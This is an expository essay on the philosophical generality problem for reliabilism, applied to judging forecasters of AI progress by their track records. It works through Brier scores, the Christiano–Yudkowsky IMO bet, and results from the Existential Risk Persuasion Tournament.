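# Judging AI forecasters by their track record: the generality problem for reliabilism

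## What does it mean to call a forecaster reliable?

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. These theories hold that a belief is justified when its source tends to produce true beliefs, and unjustified when it doesn't. People apply much the same standard to each other, for example when they go back to a mechanic who usually finds the fault.

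Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) are unusually open to this kind of test, because they put numbers on claims about the future and some of those claims can later be checked. They give probabilities for next year's scores on AI tests, for AI companies' revenue, for the arrival of machines that match humans at most work, and for catastrophe before 2100. A reader who cannot follow their reasoning can still check their record. But any record covers only some questions, and most of the difficulty in judging these forecasters comes from that.

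### Reliable processes

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper, *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the best-known version of process reliabilism. According to this theory, a belief is justified when the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly qualify, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization do not.

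Goldman gives the example of Jones, who believes he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is only weakly justified if he caught a brief glimpse of the animal from far away, but much better justified if he had a good look at it from 30 yards. Goldman's explanation is that people are wrong more often when they glance at distant things than when they take their time looking at near ones.

Goldman deliberately left some of this vague. He set no exact threshold, but said a process can justify beliefs without being perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above one half. He also declined to say whether a "tendency" is the share of true beliefs that a process actually produces over the long run or the share it would produce in other realistic circumstances. The two shares are usually about the same, but they may differ for a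 forecaster. Forty scored forecasts give an actual frequency, while a reader wants to know how the same forecaster would do on the next forty, perhaps after the field has changed.

Goldman also recognized in the 1979 paper that only a repeatable kind of process, such as looking at distant animals in a hurry, can be right 80% of the time, since a single glimpse of a goat is either right or wrong. Philosophers call the repeatable kind a process type and the single, unrepeatable course of thought a process token. Goldman saw that a token belongs to many types, some broad and some narrow, and he admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing among them.

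### Experts in domain D

Goldman later extended the idea from beliefs to people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes an expert in domain D as someone who has many true beliefs about D and the skill to apply them successfully to new questions in D. This skill matters for forecasting because a forecaster's questions are always new.

By Goldman's standard, an expert has more true beliefs in a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Expertise also requires some absolute amount of truth, though Goldman concedes that nobody can say exactly how much. If nearly everyone holds many false beliefs about a domain, a person who avoids a few of the popular errors is still not an expert. Similarly, when forecasting questions are hard, the best forecaster in a field may still be a bad one.

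Goldman's *Expertise* (2016) puts more weight on what experts do for others. It defines an expert in D as someone who can help other people, especially laypeople, solve problems in D that they could not solve alone. Goldman still bases this ability on having true beliefs and avoiding error. He also asks whom an expert should be compared with, and suggests that the best physician of the eighth century was an expert for the time, despite holding more false medical beliefs than an average physician today. Quast's *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise* (2018) likewise treats expertise as relative to a domain and to a contrast class, the people whom the expert is supposed to surpass.

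All these definitions include a variable, D, that the user has to specify. This is easy for the history of opera, one of Goldman's examples, but harder for forecasting. Goldman remarks that weather forecasts one or two days ahead are quite accurate and forecasts eight days ahead are not. A meteorologist is therefore an expert if D is "tomorrow's weather", but the same person may fail the test if D is "next week's weather".

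### How a forecast gets a score

Goldman argues that laypeople can check an expert's record without knowing the answers in advance, because many answers become public with time. His example is the statement that an eclipse of the sun will occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If someone keeps predicting such things correctly, laypeople can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even if they don't know what it is.

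Forecasting tournaments routinely score forecasts against outcomes. The organizer writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, and forecasters state probabilities. Once the answer is known, the organizer applies the rule. The question is then a resolved question, and forecasts on it can be scored. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the example of whether, before 2025, a G20 country would suffer an infrastructure disaster that cost over $1 billion and was widely attributed to an AI cyberattack.

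A probability is not true or false in the way a belief is. Someone who said 30% about an event that then happened was not simply wrong. So scorers measure the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, which dates from 1950:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an AI system reaching a certain test score by December and 10% to an AI company reaching a certain revenue, and both happen.

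- Squared gaps: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 on the test score, and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 on the revenue.
- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.425.

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Our forecaster therefore did worse over the pair than someone who shrugged at both questions, although she did very well on one of them. (An older version of the score adds up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a forecast of 75% for an event that happened scores 0.125; on the scale used above it would score half that.)

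Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30.

By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% probability still has an expected score of 0.21, while one who correctly gives 95% has an expected score of about 0.05. A low score may therefore come from easy questions. It is safest to compare forecasters who answered the same questions, so tournaments often give every team an identical list.

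A forecaster can also look reliable through luck. Goldman points out that many of the questions experts answer, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure a patient, have so many possible answers that nobody gets them right by guessing. But a guess can easily be right on a yes/no forecasting question, so a track record shows little about reliability until it includes many resolved questions.

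### Who forecasts AI

The word "superforecaster" comes from a series of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored to find better ways of predicting geopolitical events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year they grouped the top 2% into teams for the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

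*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that forecasters chosen after a good year did not slip back towards the average for two years running. One would expect them to, since luck had helped some of them. They also stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, which is good evidence of a real and fairly general skill. But this evidence covers only questions with time horizons of a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021).

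Organizers of these studies choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record, and many have no such record. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 170 participants, half superforecasters and half subject-matter experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically people who worked on the risks in question at academic departments, research labs or think tanks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of monthly surveys about AI, the experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists.

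The label "domain expert" covers rather different people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares academic economists, employees of AI companies and AI policy researchers as separate groups, along with highly accurate forecasters and the general public. An economist may be an expert on wages and a layperson on how engineers train AI systems, so the term "domain expert" has the same gap as Goldman's definition.

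Goldman also distinguishes between a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want answered, and its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent people in the field make of it. A person can know the secondary material thoroughly and still be largely wrong on the primary questions. Goldman counts such a person as an expert only in a weak sense. An AI researcher who has read everything on why systems improve may well be in that position when asked how good those systems will be next year. The job title therefore doesn't establish or rule out that someone is a reliable forecaster.

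A newer and looser group consists of AI forecasting specialists, who mainly forecast AI progress. Some work at the AI Futures Project, a research group. Two of its researchers worked with AI Digest on a survey in which anyone could forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

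Most of the respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the group as junior, rating the risk of an AI catastrophe as high and expecting powerful AI fairly soon. Answering a survey doesn't make anyone a specialist, but exercises like this one give actual specialists a scored record on AI questions, which they otherwise lack.

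### What they forecast

Benchmark questions are the easiest to settle. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which an AI system gets a numerical score, and forecasters predict the best score any system will reach by a given date. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, included such questions about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. About half the questions in the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development.

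Questions about revenue and adoption cover how much money AI companies take in, how many people and firms use their products, and how this affects the economy. Most also resolve within a year or a few years. The answers depend on customers, prices and competitors as well as on what the systems can do, so forecasting them takes more than knowledge of the technology.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive, roughly the point at which machines can do most of the work that people do, vary widely with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND that language models drafted and people checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked two questions a casual reader might take for one. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task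 by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of human labor until 2116.

Questions about catastrophe, such as whether AI will have caused human extinction by 2100, are the hardest to check. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 59 questions about long-run existential risks. A forecast on the extinction question can be scored only if humanity survives, and not until the end of the century.

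Organizers often ask these kinds of questions together. The Metaculus survey asked people to predict the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 and to estimate how likely it was that human-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. Only the first answer will let us judge, within a few years, how good a forecaster the respondent is.

### Reliable about what?

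Even among questions that resolve quickly, accuracy can vary by topic. The forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 in December 2024 and scored them a year later. The benchmark predictions were somewhat too high, and the revenue prediction was much too low. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents to the AI Digest survey as a group were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth.

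An invented example shows how the mix of questions can change which forecaster scores better, even when their skill stays the same. Ana averages a Brier score of 0.10 on benchmark questions and 0.40 on revenue questions. Ben averages 0.20 on both. If a tournament has 20 benchmark questions and 5 revenue questions, Ana finishes with 0.16 and beats Ben. If it has 5 benchmark questions and 20 revenue questions, she finishes with 0.34 and loses to him. That is also worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time.

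Calling Ana reliable is therefore incomplete until we say what she is reliable about. She has a good claim to being reliable about AI benchmarks, but whether she counts as reliable about AI as a whole depends on how many revenue questions the organizer happened to write.

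## What is the generality problem, and what form does it take for forecasters?

The generality problem is how to specify, by a principled rule, which type of process must be reliable for a belief to be justified. Philosophers raised it about single beliefs long before anyone applied it to people like Ana. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and Richard Feldman turned it into an objection to reliabilism in a 1985 paper, *Reliability and Justification*. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, stated the version that most later writers address.

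### The maple tree

Conee and Feldman begin with an ordinary case. Smith has good eyesight and knows what common trees look like. On a sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a nearby maple, and comes to believe there is a maple near the house. Her belief is plainly justified, and a reliabilist wants to say this is because a reliable process produced it.

But what is the process? Light from the tree reached Smith's eyes, a series of events followed in her brain, and she ended up with a belief. This series is the process token, which has no success rate of its own. The reliabilist therefore has to look at a type, and Conee and Feldman point out that Smith's token belongs to all of these:

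- forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable;
- judging that a maple is near because something has the distinctive look of maple leaves, which is much more reliable;
- classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves;
- telling the species of a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable.

The last type does apply, because a window pane is a solid obstruction even though it is transparent. A process belongs to as many types as it has properties, so the list never ends.

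Reliability also doesn't rise steadily as the types get narrower. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, imagines believing a report in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that Barack Obama is the president. Believing something because a newspaper printed it is very reliable, believing it because *The Onion* printed it is highly unreliable, and coming to believe that Obama is the president was, in 2012, very reliable again. So a judge can't start with a broad type and narrow it until the success rate stops changing.

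For Conee and Feldman, "the relevant type" is the one type whose reliability determines whether the belief is justified. Until reliabilists say how to identify it, their theory doesn't imply whether Smith's belief, or anyone else's, is justified. Conee and Feldman say philosophers often miss this because they describe a process in one way and judge the belief from that description alone.

### Too narrow and too broad

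Feldman's 1985 paper identified two ways of choosing a process type badly. Kampa illustrates both in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, using his own belief that he is writing an essay.

Suppose the relevant type is "inferring that one is writing this essay on January 1 at noon". Only one process token belongs to this type, and it produced a true belief, so the type has a success rate of 100% and the belief counts as perfectly justified. If the belief had been false, the rate would have been zero. This is called the single-case problem. When a type has only one token, its reliability depends only on whether that token's belief is true, so even a lucky guess counts as perfectly justified.

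If the relevant type is just "inferring", Kampa's belief shares a type with hasty generalizations and elementary fallacies, so all of them get the same grade. This is the no-distinction problem. The type "glancing out of the window" has the same defect, because a glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has.

Forecasting has a less obvious version of the single-case problem, because a type can include many forecasts that all depend on the same outcome. Suppose a thousand people answer the same yes/no question. If the answer turns out to be yes, those who gave higher probabilities look more accurate, however they reasoned, even though that one outcome may have been a fluke.

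At the other extreme, "technology" is such a broad type that a single grade for it would average over quite different errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the questions resolved so far from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50.

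### What would count as a solution

Avoiding these extremes still leaves a great many types in between. Conee and Feldman set three conditions on any rule for choosing among them.

Conee and Feldman require the rule for choosing the relevant type to be principled. They compare the reliabilist who talks about "the relevant type" to someone who claims that "the suitable type of horse" wins races. If this person waits for each result and then names some feature of the winner, we learn nothing about horses from the claim. People do the same with forecasters when they credit someone with reliability about AI after a good AI forecast, but say after a bad one that the question was really about mathematics. Conee and Feldman allow the rule to be vague, or to depend on context, as long as it gives an answer wherever there is a definite fact about whether the belief is justified.

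The rule's verdicts must also be defensible. A rule that groups forecasts by the day of the week they were made is general and assigns exactly one type to every forecast, but its verdicts are not defensible, because nobody thinks all forecasts made on a Tuesday deserve equal trust.

Finally, the rule must keep to the spirit of reliabilism, which means describing types without epistemic terms such as "justified" or "good evidence". Conee and Feldman imagine a theory with only two relevant types, beliefs based on adequate evidence and beliefs based on inadequate evidence. Its verdicts might be excellent, but they would depend on whether the evidence was adequate, not on reliability. "Forecasts by people who really understand AI" has the same problem, since one has to know whose judgment is good before sorting anybody into it. "Forecasts by people who have published papers on machine learning"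 meets the requirement, because anyone can check who belongs without first deciding who is right. It may still fail the test of defensible verdicts.

Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for meeting all three conditions were "worse than bleak", though other philosophers have kept proposing solutions. Kampa notes that some now think the problem faces every major theory of justification. Anyone who trusts people on the strength of their track records would gain little by giving up reliabilism, because they would still have to decide which record to look at.

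### One forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, had put the probability above 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the tournament of the same year, superforecasters gave the eventual outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts gave it 8.6%.

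In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems, with the same time limits as the human contestants and no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Christiano later confirmed that the question had resolved yes.

Christiano's forecast gets a Brier score of (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85, which is very bad. But if the event really had an 8% chance, it would still happen about one time in twelve, and an excellent forecaster would then get the same score. To learn whether he forecast badly, we have to look at other forecasts of the same type. The table lists some of the possible types.

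| Sorted by | Types that Christiano's forecast belongs to |
|---|---|
| Subject | forecasts about the IMO; about AI and mathematics; about AI test results; about AI; about technology |
| Method | forecasts after a few hours' thought; after a look at past problems and medal thresholds; from intuition about a field the forecaster has never worked in; without a trend to extrapolate |
| Time horizon | forecasts more than a year ahead; three to four years ahead |
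| Period | forecasts from 2022; forecasts about the years 2022 to 2025 |

A judge can combine these 13 types. Taking at most one from each row gives (5 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 270 options, including "any forecast at all" for taking none. One option is "forecasts from 2022 about AI and mathematics, three to four years ahead, from intuition about an unfamiliar field", which would include hardly any resolved questions.

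Even the narrowest subject in the table covers very different questions. One of them, Metaculus' *How many gold medals will the United States win* (2021), is about the human contestants at the 2022 IMO. Someone who follows the American team closely might do very well on it and know nothing about AI.

The methods are just as hard to identify. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt describes how professional forecasters work on questions such as next year's AI benchmark scores. They use base rates, extrapolate trends, compare the views of experts and think about possible surprises. One forecast may draw on all of these, so that no single method produced it.

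A question's apparent subject can also change after the forecast. In 2022, Christiano treated the IMO question as one about theorem proving, a field in which companies had invested little. In 2025, OpenAI said it had achieved the result with a general approach, not a narrow method built for the task. A judge in 2022 would probably have classified the forecast as one about automated theorem proving, while a judge today might well classify it as one about general-purpose language models. Choosing between these classifications requires a principled rule that doesn't depend on which one makes Christiano look better.

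### Judging the person

Philosophers have to choose a type of process when they ask whether Smith's belief is justified, and a domain when they apply Goldman's definition of an expert. Anyone who judges a forecaster by a track record has to make both choices, because each forecast in the record has a method and a subject.

A forecaster's domain and method often coincide in the record but not in later questions. Ana, the invented forecaster with the good benchmark scores and the bad revenue scores, may have extrapolated a trend on every benchmark question and guessed on every revenue question. She is then reliable both about benchmarks and when she has a trend to extrapolate, and her past scores fit both descriptions equally well. The next question might concern a new benchmark with no earlier results to extrapolate from. We should trust her on it if the domain is what matters, but not if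 the method is.

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky shows how quickly people move from judging a forecast to judging the forecaster. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of "epistemic credit" if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, and log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If no AI won, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, since log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13. An earlier version of the post converted the credit into trust, so that someone who had given the two men equal weight would now give Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano.

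Christiano soon withdrew this as a recommendation. One reader had objected that a weight of about 1.05 would be more sensible than 2, given how little effort either man had put into the question. Another commented that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, whereas readers wanted to know whose underlying model of AI was right. In effect, this objection treats quick forecasts and carefully worked-out models as different types of method, with success at one being limited evidence about the other.

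A separate difficulty is deciding which questions Yudkowsky's extra weight would apply to. Christiano didn't specify a domain, but he did say that the result would reveal little about how well trend extrapolation works or whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. A reader who gave Yudkowsky double weight on every question about AI would go well beyond what the bet tested.

### Which stretch of thinking?

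Besides the question of which type a process token belongs to, Weatherson argues that the token itself is uncertain. He describes a trip from Michigan to see a friend in New York. His last step to the friend's door completes a walk from the subway, a journey by public transport from the airport, and the whole trip from Michigan. If he is good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at catching planes, the walk is a reliable process and the whole trip is not. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether his arrival was reliable without specifying the process. Beliefs also come at the end of several overlapping processes of different lengths. Weatherson calls the question of which one counts the temporal generality problem.

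Forecasters face the generality problem whenever they revise a forecast. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the disagreement in his November 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano recalls that he first put the probability below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs. The token process could be the hour or so he spent on the medal cutoffs, the whole exchange, or the years in which he formed his general views about AI. Looking at the problems and cutoffs improved his forecast, but whatever had led him to start below 4% did not serve him well.

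In a tournament, the choice of token affects the score. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 5% for six months, 20% for the next five and 60% for the final month, after which it happens. Her last forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, but her average over the year is (6 × 0.9025 + 5 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.16)/12 ≈ 0.73. So she is good if the token is her final judgment, but poor if it is the year's work. Organizers choose by convention. The Metaculus question about American gold medals stayed open from November 2021 to July 2022, but its "spot scoring time" was the day after it opened, so a score taken then reflects only a day's thinking. Such a convention is fair to the competitors because they all face the same rule, but it doesn't establish which stretch of thinking best indicates how a forecaster will do next time.

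Weatherson considers whether a better description of the last step would solve the problem. Someone hears an astrologer say that Napoleon will win the US presidential election of 2013, believes it, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction looks fine by itself, but the whole process that led from the astrologer to the conclusion is very unreliable. Weatherson replies that the last step was a deduction from an unreliably formed belief, which is also an unreliable type of process. The same reply works for a forecaster who updates carefully from a silly starting point.

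Weatherson doubts that it works everywhere. Suppose a person reads a dependable instrument, believes what it displays, and concludes that the instrument was accurate on this occasion. Each step seems reliable, but the whole procedure checks the instrument by trusting its reading, so it could not reveal an error. The conclusion therefore comes from both a reliable short process and an unreliable long one, and reliabilism appears to make it both justified and unjustified. Weatherson doesn't claim that this refutes the theory, but he finds it hard to see a natural solution.

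Readers of long-range forecasts can make the same mistake. They accept a forecaster's prediction for 2050 because she is usually right, and then count it among her correct predictions.

### The reference class problem

Forecasters face a close relative of the generality problem, known as the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a particular man of 50 will live to 80. He smokes and runs marathons, and both his parents lived past 90. Smokers, marathon runners and the children of long-lived parents have different survival rates, and he belongs to all three groups. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, call this the "individual" version of the problem, because it concerns the probability of a single case.

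Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem arise for accounts of probability other than frequentism, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency. Many people regard it as a problem only for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an outcome within a class. Some versions of the other accounts avoid the problem, but Hájek thinks they do so by saying too little about probability to explain why anyone should be guided by it.

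His own proposal is that probabilities are relative to a class through and through. Textbooks usually start with the plain probability $P(A)$ and define the probability of $A$ given $B$ from it:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Hájek reverses the order and treats $P(A\mid B)$ as basic. The man has one probability of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, and there is no further, class-free probability against which either could be correct or incorrect. According to Hájek, this dissolves the metaphysical problem of which class yields the true probability. An epistemological problem remains, because the man has to use some number when he plans his pension.

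The same may be true of reliability. Ana has one level of accuracy on benchmark questions and another on revenue questions, and perhaps there is no further fact about whether she is reliable overall. This seems right, but it is hard for a reliabilist to stop there, because people ordinarily say that Smith is justified in believing there is a maple outside, without adding "relative to judgments from leaf shape". And like the man with the pension, a reader of Ana's latest forecast has to use some class to decide how far to trust it.

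### Classes of events and classes of questions

People use the phrase "reference class" for both problems because they are similar, and this causes confusion in arguments about AI. An event reference class is a class of past events that a forecaster uses to set a base rate for a future event. A question type is a class of questions over which someone measures the forecaster's accuracy.

For the IMO forecast, one event reference class was the set of earlier contests, in which no AI had won gold. Another was the set of famous AI challenges, some of which researchers had met sooner than most people expected. The forecaster's choice between such classes affects whether he says 2% or 20%. Whoever judges him later chooses the question type, which changes what his 8% forecast indicates about him but not the forecast itself.

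The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants with a rule that always predicts no change, which uses the recent past as the event reference class for every question. Individual forecasters failed to beat this rule across all resolved questions, partly because many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The rule therefore has a good record if the question type is the whole tournament, but it was bound to do badly on AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than participants expected.

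A forecaster can also lack a good reference class for an event and still have a usable type for the question. Christiano noted that he had almost no trend to extrapolate for the IMO, but his forecast was easy to score, and it belongs to broader types, such as forecasts about AI test results, that contain many resolved questions. So when critics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class, that alone does not show that nobody could forecast it reliably.

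The confusion is hardest to avoid when one list of past cases can serve both purposes. A familiar argument holds that predictions of doom have always failed, so predictions of doom from AI deserve little belief. The list of failed predictions can be read as an event reference class, which suggests that predicted catastrophes rarely occur, or as the record of a certain kind of forecaster, which suggests that people who predict catastrophes are bad at it. Someone who wants to resist the first conclusion has to show that AI differs from the earlier threats, while resisting the second requires showing that today's forecasters differ from the earlier ones, perhaps because they reason more carefully or have done well on other questions.

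Readers could make the same mistake in the opposite direction after the recent surprises about AI. Across the tournament's three AI benchmarks and the IMO, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened. Readers may conclude that AI milestones tend to arrive early, and raise the probability of the next one. They may also conclude that superforecasters' probabilities for AI progress tend to be too low, and adjust them upwards. But superforecasters have seen these results too, and may already have raised their forecasts. If they have, a reader who adjusts the new forecasts upwards because of the old record counts the same surprise twice.

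## How does the choice of question type change who counts as reliable?

Ana and Ben swapped places because the organizer changed the mix of questions. A ranking can also change when the questions and forecasts stay the same but the judge sorts them into different types.

### Two forecasters and forty questions

Two more invented forecasters, A and B, answer the same 40 questions about technology. Thirty are about subjects other than AI, such as batteries, rockets and vaccines. Six are about AI benchmark scores, and four are about the revenue of AI companies. The table gives each forecaster's average Brier scores.

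| Question type | Number of questions | A | B | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI technology | 30 | 0.15 | 0.22 | A |
| AI benchmarks | 6 | 0.45 | 0.10 | B |
| AI revenue | 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | A |
| All AI | 10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | B |
| All technology | 40 | 0.20 | 0.215 | A |

The last two rows are weighted averages of the rows above them. Over all 40 questions, A averages (30 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.20)/40 = 0.20, and B averages (30 × 0.22 + 6 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.35)/40 = 0.215. Over the ten AI questions, A averages (6 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.20)/10 = 0.35, and B averages (6 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.35)/10 = 0.20.

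Suppose a reader wants to know how much an AI company will earn next year, and A and B disagree. A has the better record on technology questions, B has the better record on AI questions, and A has the better record on AI revenue questions. The reader's question fits all three descriptions, and none of them is contrived. She could choose the narrowest one, but then she would be trusting A based on only four questions.

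The choice of type also affects whether A and B count as reliable at all. By Goldman's absolute standard, a forecaster who does worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, has little claim to expertise. Both A and B beat 0.25 on technology, but only B beats it on AI, and only A beats it on AI revenue. The same record can therefore be fairly summarized as showing that A is unreliable about AI or that A is reliable about AI revenue.

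### Why averages allow this

An average over several types of question weights each type by the number of questions in it. Each type's effect on the comparison between A and B is A's score minus B's on that type, multiplied by its number of questions. A negative result favors A.

- Non-AI technology: 30 × (0.15 − 0.22) = −2.1
- AI benchmarks: 6 × (0.45 − 0.10) = +2.1
- AI revenue: 4 × (0.20 − 0.35) = −0.6

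A's small advantage on 30 questions exactly cancels B's large advantage on six, so the overall winner depends on the four revenue questions. If the judge counts only the AI questions, the other 30 drop out, and B's +2.1 on benchmarks outweighs A's −0.6 on revenue.

The organizer sets the weights by choosing how many questions of each type to write, and may have had no particular reason for writing six benchmark questions. With eight, and the same average for each type, B would have won the tournament by 0.210 to 0.212. A judge might also weight the three types equally by averaging their scores, in which case B wins by 0.223 to 0.267 on the original 40 questions. Someone who asks which forecaster is better "overall" still has to choose the weights.

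When A and B answer the same questions, their ranking can reverse only if each is better on at least one type of question. If A is better on every type, A is also better on any mix of them.

This protection disappears when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose D is better than C both on AI questions (0.35 against 0.40) and on other technology questions (0.10 against 0.12). D answers 30 AI questions and 10 others, while C answers 10 AI questions and 30 others. D looks worse overall, with 0.2875 against C's 0.19, because D answered more of the hard questions. This is Simpson's paradox, and it is a risk whenever experts answer only questions in their own field and generalists answer everything.

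### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best real example is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts. The institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-run accuracy was associated with particular views about the long run.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts in groups with other experts. Next, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more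 accurate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. This helps with the comparison here, because if the groups had converged, we could learn little from their final forecasts about which group had started with the better judgment.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions counted by the institute had resolved. The tournament had 59 main questions, so the institute presumably counted each date within a question separately. The resolved questions concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

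Across all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting within their own domains. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve. This difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

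If the question type is "every resolved question in the tournament", there is no good reason to prefer one group, superforecasters or domain experts, over the other.

### Four questions about AI

The results are different for questions about AI. Three of the resolved questions were about the best score an AI system would reach on the benchmarks MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The other was the question about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

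| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected less progress than there was, but the experts did better on every question. The last column gives the ratio of the two groups' probabilities, the measure used in Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky. Multiplying the four ratios is one way to express the experts' advantage as a single number, and it gives about 65 to 1, or six bits.

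That number is much too high, mainly because multiplying treats the four questions as unrelated. Under this assumption, the superforecasters gave the four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts gave them about 1 in 500. It's hard to believe the superforecasters would have accepted those odds. If they had learned that AI systems were doing far better than expected on MATH, they would surely have raised their forecasts for MMLU, since both results depended on how fast language models were improving. If the four results had been perfectly correlated, they would have amounted to one question, with a ratio between 2 and 4. The real strength of the evidence lies between that and 65, and four questions are too few to say where.

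The three benchmark ratios are also inflated by the kind of probability they compare. A benchmark score can fall almost anywhere on a scale, so a figure like 21.4% is most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. A proper comparison would use the probability each group put on scores close to the actual one. If, for illustration, both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the product of all four ratios to about 21, even before allowing for the connections between the questions.

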